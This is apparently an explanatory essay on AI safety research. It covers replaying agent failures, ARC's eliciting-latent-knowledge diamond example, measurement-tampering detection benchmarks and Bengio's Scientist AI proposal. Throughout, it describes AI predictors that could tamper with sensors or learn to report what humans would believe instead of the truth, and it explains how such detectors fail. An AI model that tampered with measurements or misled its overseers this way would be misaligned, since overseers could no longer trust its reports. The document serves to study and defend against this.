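In one run, the agent handled a customer's refunds but sent a faulty email about them. It succeeded in five of five reruns with a corrected email and one of five with the original, so the correction raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. One diagnosing model instead changed the refund in the step before the email. The agent failed all five reruns with that change but succeeded in three of five with the original refund, so the change lowered the success rate by 60 points. Without the comparison runs, the five failures would have shown only that the change didn't help, not that it did harm.

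Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of 13 frontier models, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis also checked how often each model chose the step that the other models most often chose. This agreement had a correlation of only 0.43 with successful repair, so benchmarks that score agreement with a label may reward the wrong skill. However, a repair can work even if it isn't made at the original mistake. For example, making an agent read a policy it had skipped can rescue a run that went wrong earlier.

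Finding a fault afterwards is also easier than catching it in time, at least for some models. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs added 45.2 points when it read each run in full and knew the run had failed. Its interventions added 30.6 points when it watched the same runs step by step, without knowing the outcome, and could intervene only once.

All these results depend on restoring the earlier state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restoring five copies from each. The copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. A developer who compared the copies only with one another would have missed this, because the five copies from each saved state always behaved identically. The saved states had left out the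 position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position as well, every copy matched the original run.

An exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model that runs on its provider's computers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an alternative method that reruns a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. The method has so far been validated only on synthetic examples with known causes.

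### When separate components help

Separation helps most when each part's output has a fixed meaning. The captioning system's word list meets this condition fairly well, since "computer" should appear only if the picture contains a computer. Messages between agents are readable, but their effect also depends on where they appear to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented a model's own wrong claim as if it had come from a user, a tool or memory. The model explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the identical text appeared as its own. Anyone who replaces a message in a rerun therefore also has to preserve its apparent source.

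People also need a reference value that does not depend on the part under suspicion. The tank's second channel provides one, as does a person who looks at the photograph. An agent's choice between searching the web and writing code may have no correct answer to compare it with, which is why experts disagree. But people or programs can check many of an agent's steps, such as running a test or issuing a refund. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that a judge able to run code and tests came close to human agreement on whether the agent or the task was at fault when a programming task failed. Weaker judges too often blamed the task when the agent was at fault.

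Finally, someone has to be able to replace one part's output, undo the changes the system has made since, and rerun everything that depended on that output. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers restored the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. If a developer corrects an early message from such an agent but leaves the damaged code in place, the rerun may still fail, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the message was harmless.

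## Predictors trained on sensor readings that can be tampered with

Training a system to forecast sensor readings rewards correct forecasts equally, whether the readings reflect the world or come from a corrupted sensor. If developers then choose actions by their forecast readings, they may choose one that tampers with the sensor and makes everything look fine. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, want to find out what such a system has learned about the world, as well as what it predicts the sensors will show. Their methods have worked on some test problems and failed on others.

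Suppose a log jams the gauge from the earlier river example at 5 m while the river rises to 8 m. A forecast that the gauge will read 5 m has no error, while a forecast of 8 m has a squared error of 9. Training therefore favours 5 m. To forecast such readings reliably, the system has to take the jam into account, so it probably contains information about the jam that the forecast doesn't reveal.

### The guarded diamond

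*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor receives the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose forecast video people would judge to be good. Some of the plans it finds are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good on video as a plan that stops a thief.

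ARC proposes adding a second output branch, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions about what happened, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on scenes that people can label with confidence and hope that it will also answer correctly about plans that people cannot follow.

This training could produce either of two reporters. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *a* the actions and *v* the video, including the forecast part. The *direct translator* says what the predictor's own information implies:

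answer = D(z)

For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at each point in space. D would then find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* says what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video:

answer = H(a, v)

The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond there?"

| Scene | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
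|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft on camera | No | No | No | No |
| Obvious camera tampering | No | No | No | No |
| Undetectable camera tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three scenes reliably, and both reporters get all three right. Both therefore have the same training loss, and no amount of such data can distinguish them, as with the re-coded systems in the first section. But if 1,000 labelled scenes include five hidden thefts that people mistakenly labelled "yes", the direct translator matches 995 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the human simulator.

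Adding more cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on these, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

ARC later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one group of entries that used pairs of worlds with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers differ between the two. This would count against the human simulator, but it would equally reward a reporter that gave the two answers the wrong way round.

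### Detecting tampering when some sensors disagree

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing ways to detect tampering. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer, which the researchers withheld during training. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a *real positive* if the true answer is yes and a *fake positive* if it is no.

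| Dataset | Measurements | True answer | Fake share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that changes the contents of a vault | Shine, hardness and printed name of the contents | Is the diamond in the vault? | 20% |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | Did the AI really make the money? | 45% |
| Texts with conditional editing instructions | Whether the edited text has three properties | Did the last condition apply? | 9% |
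| Short programs | Test results | Is the program correct? | 11% |

(The last column covers only the harder, "untrusted" training examples described below. It gives the share of fakes among those whose measurements are all positive.)

In one fake positive, a piece of code removes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock in its place. Other code has already changed the vault's functions so that they always report full shine and the word "Diamond". All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone.

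Each dataset has two parts. The *trusted* set contains examples simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted* set is larger and harder, and some of its measurements are wrong, but the detector isn't given labels showing which. This split imitates the situation of a developer who understands an AI system's early, simple behaviour but not what it does after further training.

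The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a tampering detector. The method that did best on most of the datasets uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the shine sensor reports a diamond and the hardness sensor does not, someone has probably tampered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal numbers to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. The method relies on the hope, also discussed by the Alignment Research Center, that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering.

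They scored each detector by its AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the diamond code, four methods beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's results section, none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, all four did.

On the stories, the disagreement method again beat the baselines but was far from perfect. A probe trained to predict the measurements on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes. It had learned a rule that fitted every trusted example but tended to rank the harder ones in the wrong order, the failure ARC had warned about.

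The disagreement method also beat the baselines on the edited texts, but no method beat them on the programs. The language model had trouble predicting the programs' test results, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. A model that cannot tell which tests a program will pass may have little hidden knowledge to extract. The text and program datasets also lacked cases where failed tampering left strong evidence, so the disagreement method had less to learn from.

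The test was in some ways easier than detecting real tampering. The researchers and their software created the tampering in advance, and no AI system was trying to evade the detector. The diamond test also left out cases where the diamond was safe but at least one sensor would have been positive even if the diamond had been missing. These cases made up half of the generated data. The researchers excluded them because a detector that flags either missing diamonds or tampering could still discourage an AI system from tampering. As a result, the score doesn't show whether a detector can tell the two apart.

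*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, describes a related weakness. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI system successfully defends them, the scene may contain the same signs of tampering as a successful attack. A detector that penalised both could discourage the system from protecting its sensors.

### Detectors since 2023

The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so the 2023 scores are weak evidence of what is possible with today's models. Researchers have since tried several other methods. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but disagree confidently on some of the unlabelled data. In the vault, one classifier might learn to detect the diamond and another a positive sensor reading. It reports strong performance on the measurement tampering task. Someone still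 has to choose the right classifier, but that may be easier than getting a single classifier to learn the right rule.

A second approach is to look for unusual activity inside the model. A model might predict that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there or because the camera has been hacked, and its internal numbers may differ in the two cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag examples whose internal numbers differ substantially from those seen in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the approach may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

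*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method for drawing out a model's knowledge without human labels, and includes a test designed to make the method fail. The researchers made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing because nothing connected its concept of a good poem with the sun. Methods of this kind find concepts that are already prominent in the model, and "the diamond is really there" may not be more prominent than "the camera shows a diamond".

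Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent feature, the training sets were balanced and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets without each of these advantages, and no method performed reliably well on any of them. Combining methods helped only partly. A real vault would probably lack at least two of these advantages, since the video is a prominent feature and successful tampering should be rare.

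### Scientist AI: separating claims from facts

Scientist AI is a proposal to change how developers build the predictor, so that they don't have to extract its knowledge afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has two components. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the observations, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. The system has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. One proposed use is to check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

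*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a separation within the training data, in which software would mark each record as either a fact or a *communication act*, meaning that somebody said something. Facts include direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Most other material becomes a record of who said what, and when. For instance, a flat-Earth website's claim that the Earth accelerates upwards becomes the statement that the website made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

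The system then treats the truth of the claim as an unknown that may help explain why somebody made it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After one report, the probability that it is true is

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

A second, independent source of the same quality raises this to 0.9, but a source that copied the first adds nothing. A system that stored the claim as a fact would have started at 1.

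This lets users ask for either the probability that the diamond is in the vault, which the direct translator should report, or the probability that a guard would say it is there, which the human simulator reports.

However, two differently worded statements may still mean the same thing to the system. It could learn to treat "the diamond is in the vault" as "a well-informed person would say that the diamond is in the vault". Bengio and colleagues reply that a real fact has to fit many records, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims, so a wrong meaning would explain the data less well. This is plausible for facts that leave many traces, but if a hidden theft leaves the same records as a night with no theft, both meanings fit them equally well. The paper treats the intended meaning as an assumption and suggests testing it, for example by comparing the answers to both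 versions of the same question.

The 2026 design also combines measurement and prediction in one network. An *Explainer* proposes statements that might help answer a question, and a single *Predictor* estimates both the probability of those statements and the final answer. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, which leaves no intermediate statements for people to check.

### What the safety theorem assumes

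The developers train the Predictor to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from their starting assumptions and the data. They must not reward it for the consequences of its answers. For example, they could train it to predict whether an announcement will cause a bank run, but not reward it for preventing one with its announcement. Bengio and colleagues argue that this training gives the Predictor no incentive to manipulate events.

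Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if its use, even with a safety check that blocks risky answers, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. Its main theorem is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose untrained Predictors with random starting weights are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%.

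The proof is short because most of the result follows from the assumption that C exists. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, so the theorem is reassuring only if there are other reasons to think both are small.

For R, the paper gives the example of a safety check on a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 users might require the check to miss 100 dangerous replies for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be

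0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues say that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But assuming independence changes the figures enormously. If one Predictor in 1,000 had learned that a certain kind of manipulative reply is harmless, that error could produce all 10,000 misses, and the share would be at least 0.001. The argument for testing a car's parts separately had the same problem, because low sun could make several parts fail together.

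The accuracy argument assumes, among other things, that with enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior on almost all the questions people ask it. The paper's result that confident mistakes become rare follows directly from this assumption. The paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm, and it does not test whether current training methods could produce a capable Predictor.

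### A corrupted sensor can fool an honest predictor

Separating claims from facts does not by itself solve the diamond problem, because Scientist AI treats direct measurements as facts, and the software may word a measurement so that it says more than the sensor recorded. If someone has hacked the camera, "Camera 3 recorded these pixels at noon" is still true, but "The diamond was on the pedestal at noon" may be false. A system that treats the second statement as fact cannot account for the possibility that the camera is wrong. The formal model assumes that only true statements enter the data as observations.

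It would be safer to treat a sensor like a human source and record only what it reported. The system could then use other evidence to estimate the chance of tampering, as it does with the flat-Earth website. If a second camera showed something different, the probability of tampering would rise. But if a thief fooled every sensor and left no other trace, even an honest system would conclude that the diamond was probably safe.

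Bengio and colleagues recommend checking data quality and declining to answer when uncertainty is large. This helps when something looks suspicious. When nothing does, the theorem offers no protection, because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm rather than by the harm that actually occurs. If corrupted data have made the posterior inaccurate, a Predictor that matches it can still count as safe. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by missing data.

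Roger's team is more hopeful about detecting tampering than about uncovering hidden knowledge in general, because a clumsy attempt at tampering may leave evidence. For instance, if someone hacks one of two cameras, the videos will conflict. The team calls this view speculative and says some kinds of tampering might never leave evidence, even when they fail.

### Unreadable concepts and lost capability

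A predictor may also rely on concepts that people have no words for. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between the understanding that neural network training can build and what human-readable science can build with similar computing power. If the gap is large, a system restricted to human-readable theories will predict less accurately, and an unrestricted one may store its most important information in a form nobody can read.

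Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to give its reasons in ordinary language and that the Predictor assigns a probability to each. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so an explanation that doesn't support the answer should raise the training loss. They acknowledge that the Predictor could still encode beliefs it cannot express in words, and that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the experiments on concept bottleneck models, a score of 0.51 instead of 0.49 could carry information that the concept's label didn't describe, and the probabilities attached to readable statements might do the same.

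The 2026 paper argues that marking claims adds information to the data without removing any. A good Predictor could in principle still estimate the probability of each possible next word, as a language model does. This addresses the concern about lost information but not the concern about cost, since developers cannot start from an existing language model or train the Predictor by reinforcement learning on the results of its actions. Developers who need a system that acts would have to put the goals in separate, audited software that queries the Predictor. The paper leaves the design of such an agent to future work.

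Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding systems that choose plans people cannot understand, but worried that such systems might work so well that someone would have a strong incentive to build them anyway. In that case, Scientist AI could still be useful for checking the plans of more capable systems, but those systems may model the sensors more accurately than it does.
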